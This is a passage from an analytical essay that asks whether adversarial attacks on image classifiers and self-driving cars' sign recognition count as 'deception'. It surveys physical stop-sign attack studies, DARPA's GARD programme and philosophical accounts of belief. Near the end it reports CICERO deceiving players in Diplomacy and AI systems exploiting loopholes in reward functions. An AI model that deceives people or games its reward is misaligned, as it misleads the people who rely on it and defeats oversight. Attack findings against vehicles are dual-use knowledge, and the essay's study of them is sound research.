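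Detector-level scores can also be misleading. The highest score among the original attacks was 71.2 per cent, for the stop-sign team's method against YOLO v2. This is the share of detections missed, averaged over all distances, and YOLO v2 missed 66.4 per cent even when the sign was unaltered, because it could not find any sign more than 20 metres away.

A component can give a wrong output without misleading the system built on it. In the original runs against YOLO v5, the detector repeatedly missed the sign, but the car still stopped at the line. In the 2016 Tesla, by contrast, the cruise control acted on the wrong number. A wrong label from a car's classifier or detector is therefore not enough to show that an altered sign deceives the car.

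### Four cars on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at a security conference in 2025, reports the broadest test on commercial products. The researchers drove four recent cars from leading US brands past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. The cars' software was secret, so the attacks had to be developed on public detectors and transfer to the cars. The researchers used three published methods: the stop-sign team's, Jia and colleagues', and the one in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), whose designers had tested it on a real stop sign with YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. All three were meant to hide a sign. An attack succeeded if the car's screen did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

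The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public detector, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations the car displayed the sign every time. The other two attacks, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the methods' designers tested transfer themselves. Jia and colleagues had reported fooling a commercial car, but their method failed on all four cars in these tests.

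Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs, so they showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds and then hid it for up to a minute. When they drove past the spot, three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. These three cars keep a detected sign and its position in memory until they pass it, however long that takes, whereas a tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds.

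This storage makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into periods just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's chance of success in period i. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success in each of five periods, it hides a real sign 3.1 per cent of the time and plants a false one 96.9 per cent of the time. An average over frames would give 50 per cent for both. When Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to white-box attacks on public detectors, the success rate of the stop-sign team's hiding attack fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent. The method in *Seeing isn't Believing* hid a sign 45.1 per cent of the time and planted a false one 87.6 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues did not try to plant false signs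 in front of the commercial cars, so the weakness their formula predicts is untested in those cars.

Storage cannot fully explain the low success rate. The car that both successful attacks fooled stores signs, and the only car that did not store them displayed the stop sign in every run, under all six attacks tested on it. The cars also moved at only 5 miles per hour, for safety. At that speed they take about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so they have far more chances to detect the sign at least once. By the team's formula, hiding a sign should be easier at normal road speeds.

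Maps did not help the cars in these tests, since no map would show a temporary sign on a roof. They may not help on the road either. Wang and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 leading brands that offer sign recognition mention only a camera for it on their websites and in their manuals.

The rooftop tests did not include the original attack, in which a stop sign is misread as a speed limit sign. If a car first detects "Stop" and later "Speed Limit 45", the outcome depends on whether the later label replaces the stored one. The tests also measured what the car displayed, not whether it braked. A driver who sees the sign would stop regardless of the display.

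None of these studies tested a driving system built on a vision-language model. LLaVA failed almost completely under digital attack, which is a reason for concern about such systems, but the attacker in that experiment could change every pixel of the image and compute the model's gradient.

None of these experiments links a real crash or crime to an adversarial sign, but they did not include a search of accident or police records. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee research group, told Beene in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to try such signs before cars became truly autonomous.

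## The case for calling it deception

In December 2017, NIPS (now NeurIPS), the largest machine-learning conference, held a workshop called Machine Deception. The workshop's description, NeurIPS's *Machine Deception*, groups examples by who deceives whom. Bots that game a social network's ranking algorithm are machines deceiving a machine, and faked video is a machine deceiving people. The examples of "human-machine deception", where a person deceives a machine, include a "stop sign sticker for self driving cars" and the printed spectacles worn to fool face recognition.

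The organisers defined machine deception as manipulating people or machines into "believing, acting upon or otherwise accepting false information". Because of the "or", a target can count as deceived if it acts on false information without believing anything. Quartz's *AI researchers are trying to combat how AI can be used* (2017) lists adversarial examples under the topic "Fooling the machine" and names Goodfellow, of the panda paper, among the speakers and organisers. The article also compares AI systems to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's face, and raises the question of whether they "understand" enough to avoid deception. A poor grasp of the task would explain why a system is easy to fool, but it may also mean that the system understands too little for anyone to deceive it.

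### The Pentagon's deception programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, put the word into the name of a four-year programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced it, the programme manager Hava Siegelmann said that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". The announcement's main example was the altered stop sign, which it said had tricked the software of a self-driving car. (Evtimov and colleagues had in fact tested two small classifiers that never ran in a car.)

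In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA sought a theory of why learned models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios. The call describes deception attacks as ones that "induce incorrect behavior in ML systems by manipulating their inputs", a category that includes tampering with training data. This definition refers to the system's inputs and behaviour but not to its beliefs.

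DARPA (2021) released the programme's tools to the public that December. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research had put them together:

- Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD and that Armory uses.
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing physical patches against object detectors.
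- A set of defences known to be broken, from Google Research, on which researchers can practise finding faults.

By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of this work to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 but nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, gave the example of a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus.

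DARPA does not use the word "deceive" consistently. *GARD*, its web page for the programme of that name, says that tiny perturbations "could deceive an ML classifier", which applies the verb to the classifier itself. *SABER*, its page for a later programme that tests battlefield AI, instead refers to "evasion" and the ability to "manipulate" AI, and says that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. Bruce Draper, who took over GARD, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*) that an attacker's goal is "to fool an AI system—make it behave incorrectly". If fooling a system only means making it behave incorrectly, DARPA's usage is no evidence that a classifier can hold a false belief.

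### An argument from what the attacker does

A better argument for the word "deception" starts with the attacker, who wants the error. Evtimov and colleagues, for example, wrote the label "Speed Limit 45" into the formula that produced their stickers. The attacker designs the input so that the target will take it for something it is not. The target then responds as it would to the real thing, and the attacker gains from the response, as when a spammer reaches an inbox or a pirated boxing match stays online.

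Biologists ascribe deception to animals on similar grounds. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) say that deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. In their example, Y is an alarm call, X is the presence of a predator, and the receiver flees. For the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked, Y could be a message padded with innocent words, X would be that the message is legitimate, and the filter would respond by delivering it.

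Deception benefits the signaller, which separates it from error, such as an alarm call by an animal that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator. Searcy and Nowicki call the question of mental states "largely irrelevant", since the costs and benefits of a false alarm should be the same whether or not the animals have intentions and beliefs. But they leave mental states out because they are studying natural selection, and by "benefit" they mean more of an animal's genes in later generations, so their definition fits a spammer only by analogy. They also acknowledge that this "functional deception" may lack the mental underpinnings that people expect of deception in humans.

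### Camouflage for a classifier

Bolas spiders attract moths by imitating the scent of female moths, and the imitation only has to work on moths. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) stresses that a copy only needs to seem similar to the receiver, given the receiver's perceptual abilities. A stop sign with a few black and white rectangles on it doesn't look like a speed limit sign to people, but by this standard an attacker could still have disguised it as one for one classifier alone.

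On one account, deception is a kind of mimicry. A trait is deceptive if it partly copies something else and its function is to use that resemblance to cause the same representational state in a receiver as the original would, but with false content. A stick insect's shape, for example, functions to make predators represent a branch. Whether the stickers fit this definition depends partly on whether they share features with real speed limit signs or trigger the label in some other way.

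The word "function" can apply to an attack as well as to an insect. In *Deception*, an earlier paper, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) explain a thing's function as the effect that accounts for its existence. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. A screwdriver's function is to turn screws because someone designed it for that, even if nobody has ever used it. A perturbation likewise gets its function from the person who computed it to produce a wrong label.

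Artiga and Paternotte also reject the requirement that the deceiver benefit. People sometimes tell lies that leave them worse off, out of kindness or spite, and these are still lies. Deception therefore often benefits the deceiver but does not have to, and a vandal who would gain nothing from a crash could still deceive a car.

Their accounts differ on whether hiding is deception. In 2017 they allowed that stopping a receiver from learning something might be enough, but in 2023 they required the deceiver to produce or maintain a false representation. On the later account, camouflage deceives a predator that represents "no prey here", but not one that has no representation of prey.

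This affects many of the attacks on object detectors. Chen and colleagues' altered stop sign plausibly produced a false representation in the frames where the detector labelled it "person". In many other frames the detector found nothing there. A detector lists only the objects it finds, so leaving out the stop sign may not represent it as absent. In those frames, the planner is more plausibly what is deceived, if it treats a missing sign as permission to drive on.

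### What a receiver needs

Accounts of deception differ on how much of a mind the receiver needs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave one of the least demanding, because he wanted a theory of signals that would cover even bacteria. Fallis and Lewis set out his definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if senders send it systematically, benefiting themselves and harming the receiver. Fallis and Lewis dispute the details but also leave out the receiver's beliefs, and they suggest in a footnote that we might even want to talk about deceiving simple machines.

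Skyrms measures the information that a message m carries about a state q as

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q | m) / P(q))

Suppose a town has 500 stop signs and 500 speed limit signs, and an attacker alters five of the stop signs so that an otherwise perfect classifier labels them "speed limit". If the message is "an input that the classifier treats as a speed limit sign", there are 505 such inputs, five of which are stop signs. The message lowers the probability of a stop sign from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent, a change of −5.7 bits, which makes it misinformation at the five altered signs.

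But suppose the message is the exact pattern of stickers. That pattern appears only on stop signs, so it raises the probability of a stop sign from 50 to 100 per cent, or +1 bit. By this count the stickers are informative, and an observer who knew about the attack could use them to identify stop signs. Skyrms's definition gives the result that a defender of the word wants only if the message is what the classifier can distinguish. That is a reasonable choice, since Fallis and Lewis describe these as probabilities from the receiver's standpoint. (They are not the classifier's softmax confidences, which come from a single image.)

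Skyrms's receiver must also have a stake in the outcome. In the games he studies, the receiver chooses an act, and the result is better or worse for it. A classifier that labels photographs in a laboratory has no obvious stake in the answer. One could treat the label as its act and the training loss as a measure of how bad the result is for it, but the people actually harmed by a mistake are the classifier's owner or the passengers of a car that uses it.

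Artiga and Paternotte require more of the receiver's internal states but set no condition on its interests. The receiver must have a representational state, one that is about some part of the world and can be accurate or inaccurate, but it doesn't need concepts or beliefs. They leave open what makes a state representational. On one theory they consider compatible with their account, a state represents a stop sign if the receiver has a mechanism whose function is to produce that state when a stop sign is there. The theory allows learning to create such functions.

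A trained classifier seems to qualify. The training program adjusted its weights until stop signs produced a high score for "Stop", so a high score for "Speed Limit 45" when the image shows a stop sign is a false representation. On this reading, the attacker deceives the classifier itself, regardless of how the rest of the car responds. Artiga and Paternotte wrote about organisms, but extending their account to classifiers gives DARPA's phrase its best support from the literature on animal deception.

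The extension sets a low bar for deception. If design, like learning, can create functions, then a smoke alarm has a state whose function is to indicate smoke, and a prankster who sets it off with aerosol spray deceives it. Some people will accept that result. Others will conclude that the account has identified something that deception shares with simpler kinds of interference.

### Acceptance in place of belief

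Another functional account still ties deception to belief. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, originally considered deception a kind of manipulation, but changed his mind partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's 2017 argument. On his account, an act deceives if its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to. For example, women in Renaissance Venice enlarged their pupils with belladonna to look beautiful, without knowing that large pupils attract men because they suggest arousal. The practice worked by misleading people, although the women didn't intend it to.

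In this account, misleading still means causing a false belief or a less accurate credence (a degree of belief). The women's admirers could certainly have those. In an attack on a classifier, however, the intention is plain and the belief is in doubt, so dropping the requirement of intention doesn't help show that the attack is deception. It would take a separate argument to show that GoogLeNet's high confidence in "gibbon" is a degree of belief, and so an inaccurate credence, because softmax gives a confidence even for noise.

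Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, loosen the requirement on the target's side. They start from the traditional definition, on which a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, but they define belief by behaviour to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. Their substitute is what philosophers call acceptance, which means acting as though a proposition were true. An agent believes a proposition φ if

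1. it acts as though it knows that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently had it known that φ was false.

A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

They illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and an enemy who cannot tell which must decide whether to attack. The army gets 2 points if the enemy does not attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The enemy gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. The enemy attacks only armies that retreat, so a weak army scores 1 if it retreats and 2 if it defends, and it defends. Since both types defend, the enemy averages 0.9 points by holding back and 0.1 by attacking.

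The enemy never attacks. It acts as though it knew the army was strong, and it would have attacked had it known otherwise, so by the two tests it believes the army is strong. If the army is actually weak, that belief is false and the army has deceived the enemy.

Suppose a car brakes for stop signs on its own, and an attacker uses stickers to make it drive through one. Let φ be "there is no stop sign here".

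| Condition | Does the case meet it? |
|---|---|
| The car acts as though it knows φ | Yes, it drives on without stopping |
| The car would have acted differently had it known φ was false | Yes, it brakes for stop signs that it detects |
| φ is false | Yes, the altered sign is still a stop sign |
| The attacker intends to bring about the car's decision | Yes, if the attacker would not have bothered with a car that was going to drive through anyway |
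| The attacker does not believe φ | Yes, the attacker chose the sign because it was a stop sign |

By this definition, the attacker deceives the car, but mud that happens to land on the sign in the same pattern does not, because nobody intends the result. Ward and colleagues exclude a similar case, in which one submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield but noise garbles the message.

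The definition also distinguishes between experiments that have similar effects on the detector. In the simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, only the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 made the car act as though there were no sign, so only that attack could count as deceiving it. The 2016 Teslas did not brake for stop signs on their own, so no sticker could have deceived them about one. But their cruise control acted on the false reading of the taped speed limit sign, and a correct reading would have given it a different target speed.

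An observer often cannot tell from the car's behaviour which false proposition it accepts. A car that passes the sign at a steady 30 miles per hour behaves the same way whether its software has found a speed limit sign, an advertisement or nothing. If it speeds up to 45, there is better reason to say that it accepts a limit of 45. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

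A more serious difficulty is that the definition seems to count blinding as deception. Suppose someone covers the camera of a car whose software keeps driving when the camera image is blank. The car acts as though there were no stop sign, it would have stopped had it detected the sign, and the person who covered the camera intended this. All the conditions hold, yet covering a lens is not ordinarily considered deception. The definition omits the part of the attacker's plan in which the target mistakes one thing for another, which mimicry accounts for.

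A classifier that takes no action beyond labelling fits the definition poorly. GoogLeNet only labelled the panda "gibbon". Agents in the model of Ward and colleagues make decisions and have utilities, so applying the definition to GoogLeNet requires treating the label as a decision and accuracy as the utility. On that reading, the network gives the answer it would give if it knew the picture showed a gibbon, which meets the first test for belief.

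The second test concerns what GoogLeNet would have done had it known that the picture did not show a gibbon. In the model, an agent knows a proposition by observing it as an extra input to its decision. GoogLeNet has no such input. Its designers could add one and retrain the network, which would learn to avoid any label that the input ruled out. But any classifier trained for accuracy could pass the test this way for any mistake it makes, so we learn nothing about GoogLeNet from its passing.

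A spam filter passes the test more convincingly, because the software around the classifier already delivers the messages it accepts and blocks the rest. When padded spam gets through, the filter acts as though the message were legitimate, and it would have blocked the message if the label had been right. If acceptance is enough for deception, Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack is a better example of it than the panda is.

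## The case against: a classifier sorts, it does not believe

Heather Roff, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, opens her 2020 IEEE Spectrum essay *AI Deception* with the stop sign and the panda. She writes that people in AI hear a lot about attacks meant to "deceive" a system into "believing, or to be more accurate, classifying, something incorrectly". The quotation marks around "deceive" are hers, and she also puts them around "thinking" when she mentions cars that mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

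Roff gives no argument for this correction. Her main complaint is that work on fooling AI systems had crowded out the study of systems that learn to deceive on their own. Someone could agree with that complaint and still think "deceive" is the right word for what the stickers do.

She is also less strict about the deceiver than about the target. Intent seems to need a theory of mind, an understanding that others have their own beliefs and aims, but she allows that an agent without one can learn to deceive, for instance by hiding resources or sending false information. One could then ask why a target needs a mind if a deceiver doesn't. The usual answer is that deception by definition leaves its target with a false belief.

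### The traditional definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* begins with the dictionary, which defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. This is too broad, because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. Many philosophers therefore require intention. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers have proposed several changes to this definition.

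| Proposed change | Example |
|---|---|
| The deceiver need not think the belief false, only not think it true | Michael has no opinion about a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it is dangerous |
| Keeping someone in a false belief also counts | Someone is about to give up a false belief, and the deceiver prevents it |
| The false belief must rest on evidence that the deceiver produces | A book that claims to prove there are vampires in England can deceive its reader, but causing the same belief by electric shock is not deception |
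| Removing or preventing a true belief also counts | A person hides the part of the newspaper that reports an earthquake |
| Deliberately allowing any of these also counts | An adult does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus |
| Deception need not be intentional | A speaker announces a talk on the philosopher David Lewis, and the listener takes it to be about C. S. Lewis |

Some of these versions drop the deceiver's intention or the falsity of the resulting belief, but all of them define deception by what happens to the target's beliefs. None of them excludes machines as such. According to the encyclopedia, the traditional definition applies to anything that can have beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants.

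The fourth change bears on whether hiding a sign can be deception, the point on which Artiga and Paternotte's two accounts differ. Critics of the idea say that it cannot, because not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga.

The technical term "adversarial example" requires much less than "deceive" does. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that he coined the term and prefers the broad definition, which mentions a mistake but no belief. He measures the mistake against a standard of correct behaviour. An adversarial example can also fail to cause a mistake, which is why researchers can report error rates on them. "Deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt that produces no false belief does not count as deceiving.

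### Does a classifier's output work like a belief?

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have that attitude, but several features recur in the main theories set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006): a belief has content, connects with other beliefs, responds to evidence, and combines with desires to guide action. LISA-CNN, the small road-sign classifier that the stickers misled, is a good test case because it is simple and its weights are public.

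Of the requirements for belief, the classifier comes closest to meeting the one for content, because its training gives some reason to say that the score for "Stop" is about stop signs. But people can recombine the parts of their thoughts, so anyone who can think that dogs are dull and cats are splendid can also think that dogs are splendid and cats are dull. LISA-CNN can only output one of 17 labels, and it cannot represent that a stop sign is to the left of a speed limit sign, or that the picture contains no sign.

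The links to other beliefs are almost entirely missing. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a dog barking up a tree does not believe that a squirrel is in it, because the dog lacks the other beliefs, such as that trees have roots, that it would need to have a thought about a tree. His critics reply that dogs know plenty about trees, including how they smell and how to mark territory with them. LISA-CNN would fail by either side's standard, because nothing in it connects "Stop" with braking, junctions or other cars. Its labels do affect one another through softmax, and in larger classifiers the scores of related labels can rise together, as those of "revolver" and "holster" did for the turtle labelled "rifle". That is a kind of similarity between labels, but the network does not infer one thing from another.

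Some philosophers hold that believing something requires the ability to revise that belief rationally. LISA-CNN's weights stay fixed after training, and it carries nothing over from one image to the next. If it labels the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" from 40 feet and then "Stop" from 5 feet, the second label does not correct the first, because the network has kept no record of the first. Training did adjust the weights in response to errors, but it ended before anyone showed the network this sign.

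Beliefs guide action together with desires. A person who believes that it will rain, for example, takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. LISA-CNN has no desires and does not act on the label it produces.

Philosophers often measure degrees of belief by betting. Someone who is 75 per cent sure that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. By that measure, GoogLeNet's high confidence in "gibbon" is not a degree of belief, because GoogLeNet makes no bets for it to govern. If a programmer connected GoogLeNet to software that does bet, the combined system, not GoogLeNet, would be ready to bet. Even a high degree of belief may fall short of belief, since someone with a ticket in a fair lottery can put the chance of losing at 99.99 per cent and still treat the result as an open question.

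Daniel Dennett's theory of belief is the most promising one for someone who wants to say that a classifier can be deceived. On his view, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from its physics or design but fairly easy to predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally. He accepts that a sophisticated enough chess program would qualify, since an opponent can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to defend its queen.

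This gives us little reason to attribute beliefs to LISA-CNN. We could say that it believes the sign reads 45 and wants to report the truth, but the only evidence for that belief is the label, which is also the only behaviour to predict. An observer who knew only that the network had been shown a stop sign, and assumed it was rational, would predict "Stop". Evtimov and colleagues could predict the wrong label because they had computed it from the weights.

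A whole car comes closer to having beliefs than a classifier alone does. Three of the four cars in the rooftop tests kept detected signs in memory. Such a memory is about a particular place, outlasts the image that caused it and affects what the car displays. Under a tolerant theory of belief, that may be enough. The objection that there is no belief to make false is therefore much stronger for the classifier in the panda example than for a car that remembers signs.

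### Being wrong without believing anything

Something without beliefs, such as a doorbell, may still be able to represent the world wrongly. Feser (2010) uses a faulty doorbell to explain the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ringing is a sign only of the short circuit, in the way that smoke is a sign of fire. But the bell's function is to indicate that someone is pressing the button, so in a second sense the ringing still means that someone is there, which is false.

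A doorbell gets its function from the people who use it. Dretske also wanted examples of natural functions, and one was marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria away from surface water, where the oxygen is toxic to them. A bar magnet held nearby and pointing the wrong way can lead them up into that water. Dretske would say that the bacteria then misrepresent where the safe water is, but he did not think they had full beliefs. He suggested that full beliefs require an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. Neither example meets these conditions, because the bacteria's magnets involve no learning and LISA-CNN, although it has learned, does not guide any behaviour. Dretske regarded the exact boundary of belief as a matter of terminology.

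Later work extends this kind of account to neural networks. One worry is that only evolution can give a state its function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that conditions based on function are broadly compatible with representation in AI. The main difference it finds between evolution and training is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It is hard to see why this difference should prevent a trained state from having a function. One could still object that people chose the labels that define the loss, so the network's function is more like a doorbell's than a bacterium's.

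A more serious problem is saying what the state represents. Near the bar magnet, the bacteria's magnets are wrong if their job is to indicate safe water, but right if their job is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, which no longer leads to safety. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a general version of this the disjunction problem. If both stop signs and certain other things cause a state, something has to explain why it means "stop sign" and is sometimes wrong, rather than "stop sign or one of those other things" and is always right.

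In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply the problem to adversarial examples. They imagine a network, StopSignDetector, that blinks a light when it receives a picture of a stop sign. Strictly, we know only that it responds to some very complicated property of the pixels, which they call S. Most of the stop-sign pictures used in training had S, and most of the other pictures did not. An adversarial perturbation produces a picture of a stop sign without S, or a picture of something else with S. If the network's job is to detect S, it has made no mistake, and "misclassification" is the wrong word.

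Cappelen and Dever do not accept that conclusion. They use it as an objection to treating a network's outputs purely as evidence, without meaning, and argue that outputs can have meaning because of external facts such as how people trained the network. But they go too far when they suggest that training gives us no good reason to expect S to accompany stop signs in new pictures. LISA-CNN labelled most of its test pictures correctly, and the stickers show that a stop sign can appear without S when someone works to separate the two.

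Their argument is a problem for anyone who says a classifier merely sorts. If the classifier sorts by S, it sorted the altered sign correctly, so they need some other standard to call the result an error. In practice, researchers take that standard from people's labels. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) says the field has never clearly formalised misclassification, and suggests defining it as a change of label that violates the causal structure behind the data. Attempts to read a network's internal states have a similar gap. In a forum dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one speaker objects that most of this research does not deal with misrepresentation. If a signal represents stop signs just because it appears when they do, nothing makes it wrong when it appears for something else.

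The critic can judge the network by the standard its designers and users set, as with the doorbell, and say that it misrepresented the sign. This partly supports the defender of "deceive", because the target now has a false representation. But the traditional definition requires a false belief. It would be odd to say that someone who crosses a doorbell's wires to make it ring has deceived the bell as well as the person who goes to the door.

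### Noise that states nothing

Another objection is that the perturbation added to the panda image is only coloured static. The attacker makes no claim about gibbons by adding it, and so communicates nothing false. Two of the definitions Roff quotes support this objection. Bond and Robinson describe deception as "false communication to the benefit of the communicator", and Whaley also treats it as a way of communicating information.

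This is a good reason not to say that anyone lied to GoogLeNet, since a lie needs a statement, but it is a poor reason to reject "deceive". The encyclopedia's entry on lying and deception says that deceiving requires no statement. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. An unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring, and a civilian can deceive by wearing a police uniform. A person can even deceive with the truth, as when a thief who is asked whether he stole some money answers "Yeah, right, of course I did" in an ironic tone. The message need not be addressed to the person it deceives, who may be listening in on someone else's telephone call.

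Someone could therefore deceive with stickers on a sign, as with a uniform, without saying anything. But the packed bag works because the thief knows what packing usually means and draws a conclusion from it. Whether LISA-CNN does anything comparable with the stickers depends on what goes on inside it, so this objection is only as strong as the doubts about the classifier's mind.

### People who do end up with a false belief

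A critic can accept that adversarial attacks often deceive someone and still deny that they deceive the classifier. The passer-by who takes the stickers for graffiti is deceived under the traditional definition, because the attackers intended that false belief and produced the evidence for it.

People who rely on the classifier's output can also acquire false beliefs. If a security guard opens a door because a screen identifies a man in printed spectacles as an authorised employee, the man has used the software to deceive the guard. Someone who tampers with a shop's scales likewise deceives the customers, and explaining this doesn't require the scales to have beliefs. The same explanation applies when someone trusts an email because the spam filter let it through.

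The difficulty comes when nobody looks at the output. Cappelen and Dever describe a fictional bank whose software, SmartCredit, scores a mortgage applicant and rejects her with no human directly involved. Suppose an applicant found an irrelevant change to her social media accounts that raised her score, and the software approved the loan. The bank would have lost money to a trick, but no person would have had a false belief at the time. If a clerk had glanced at the score first, the same trick would have deceived the clerk. It may seem strange that a glance makes so much difference, but some courts have held in similar cases that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind.

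The critic can answer that we already draw this distinction. A burglar who talks his way past a doorman deceives him, while one who picks the lock deceives nobody, although both get in. The disagreement is about whether a classifier is more like the lock or the doorman. It is more discriminating than a lock, since it responds differently to thousands of new inputs, but it lacks most of what made the doorman deceivable, including the ability to grow suspicious and check. In the panda experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues knew what the photograph showed, so on the critic's account they deceived no one.

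### Models that describe, reason and act

Many current systems do much more than choose from 17 labels, and whether they have beliefs is disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories. These agents store representations in ordinary language that their designers meant to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. The paper grants that one kind of functionalist might deny that the agents have beliefs and desires, because their internal workings differ so much from those of humans.

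The standard objection to attributing beliefs to a language model is that its answers are inconsistent. It may answer the same question differently when the user or the wording changes, which suggests that no stable state lies behind the answers. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) contrasts this objection with an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann, who think it quite possible that language models have beliefs, because beliefs could help them predict text. On this view, whether they have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

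*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) assumes that a system has a belief if attributing it predicts the system's actions well enough. It treats the belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer reflects imperfectly, so some inconsistency is expected. It found that the probabilities models state in words are relatively good measurements of these hidden beliefs, especially in highly capable models. Unlike the attribution of a belief to LISA-CNN, this attribution can be tested against separate actions and fail. The tests cover decision problems, which are a small part of what people use language models for.

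Other definitions of belief are less demanding. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines beliefs as hidden representations of concepts that arise in response to an input. By that definition alone, GoogLeNet's middle layers might contain beliefs. But the language model in the paper's setup also reasons and then commits to a decision, which GoogLeNet does not do. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues more cautiously that what language models do depends partly on representations, rather than on memorisation alone, and treats belief as a further question.

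*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted, that attributing beliefs to AI is controversial, and that the concept of deception depends on how these questions are resolved. Suppose a car's driving model sees an altered stop sign and writes that the speed limit is 45. It then uses that sentence to choose a speed, repeats the claim when asked in other words, and withdraws it when a map disagrees. Unlike LISA-CNN's label, the claim would be connected to the model's other outputs, open to revision and used to guide action, so many theories would say that the attacker had given the model a false belief. The published attacks on LLaVA do not show whether real models behave like this, because the tests scored captions and answers without following a false one through later reasoning.

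### Two opposite meanings of "AI deception"

Researchers have since taken up the subject Roff thought they were neglecting, and two surveys of AI systems that mislead others share her essay's main title. One of them, *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others, in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Its examples include CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack.

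Park and colleagues require the target of deception to form false beliefs. They don't require the AI system that deceives to have beliefs or goals, although they think there are good arguments that some systems do. CICERO's promise is a doubtful case of deception because CICERO may not have beliefs or goals, while the altered stop sign is doubtful because the classifier it fools may not have beliefs.

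| | Altered stop sign | CICERO's promise to England |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the false signal | A person | An AI system |
| Target | A classifier, or the car that uses it | A person |
| What is clear | The attacker intends the result | The target can have false beliefs |
| What is disputed | Whether the target has beliefs | Whether the system intends anything |

Setting the deceiver's mental states aside, as Park and colleagues do, therefore helps only with CICERO.

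The second survey, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), is also looser about what can be deceived. It bases its definition on animal signalling. An AI system deceives when it sends a signal, the receiver forms a belief that does not match the sender's and acts rationally on it, and the sender benefits or could benefit. The receiver may be a human, another AI or an evaluation system. The survey even treats a reward function, a rule for scoring a system's behaviour, as a possible receiver when a system exploits a loophole in it.

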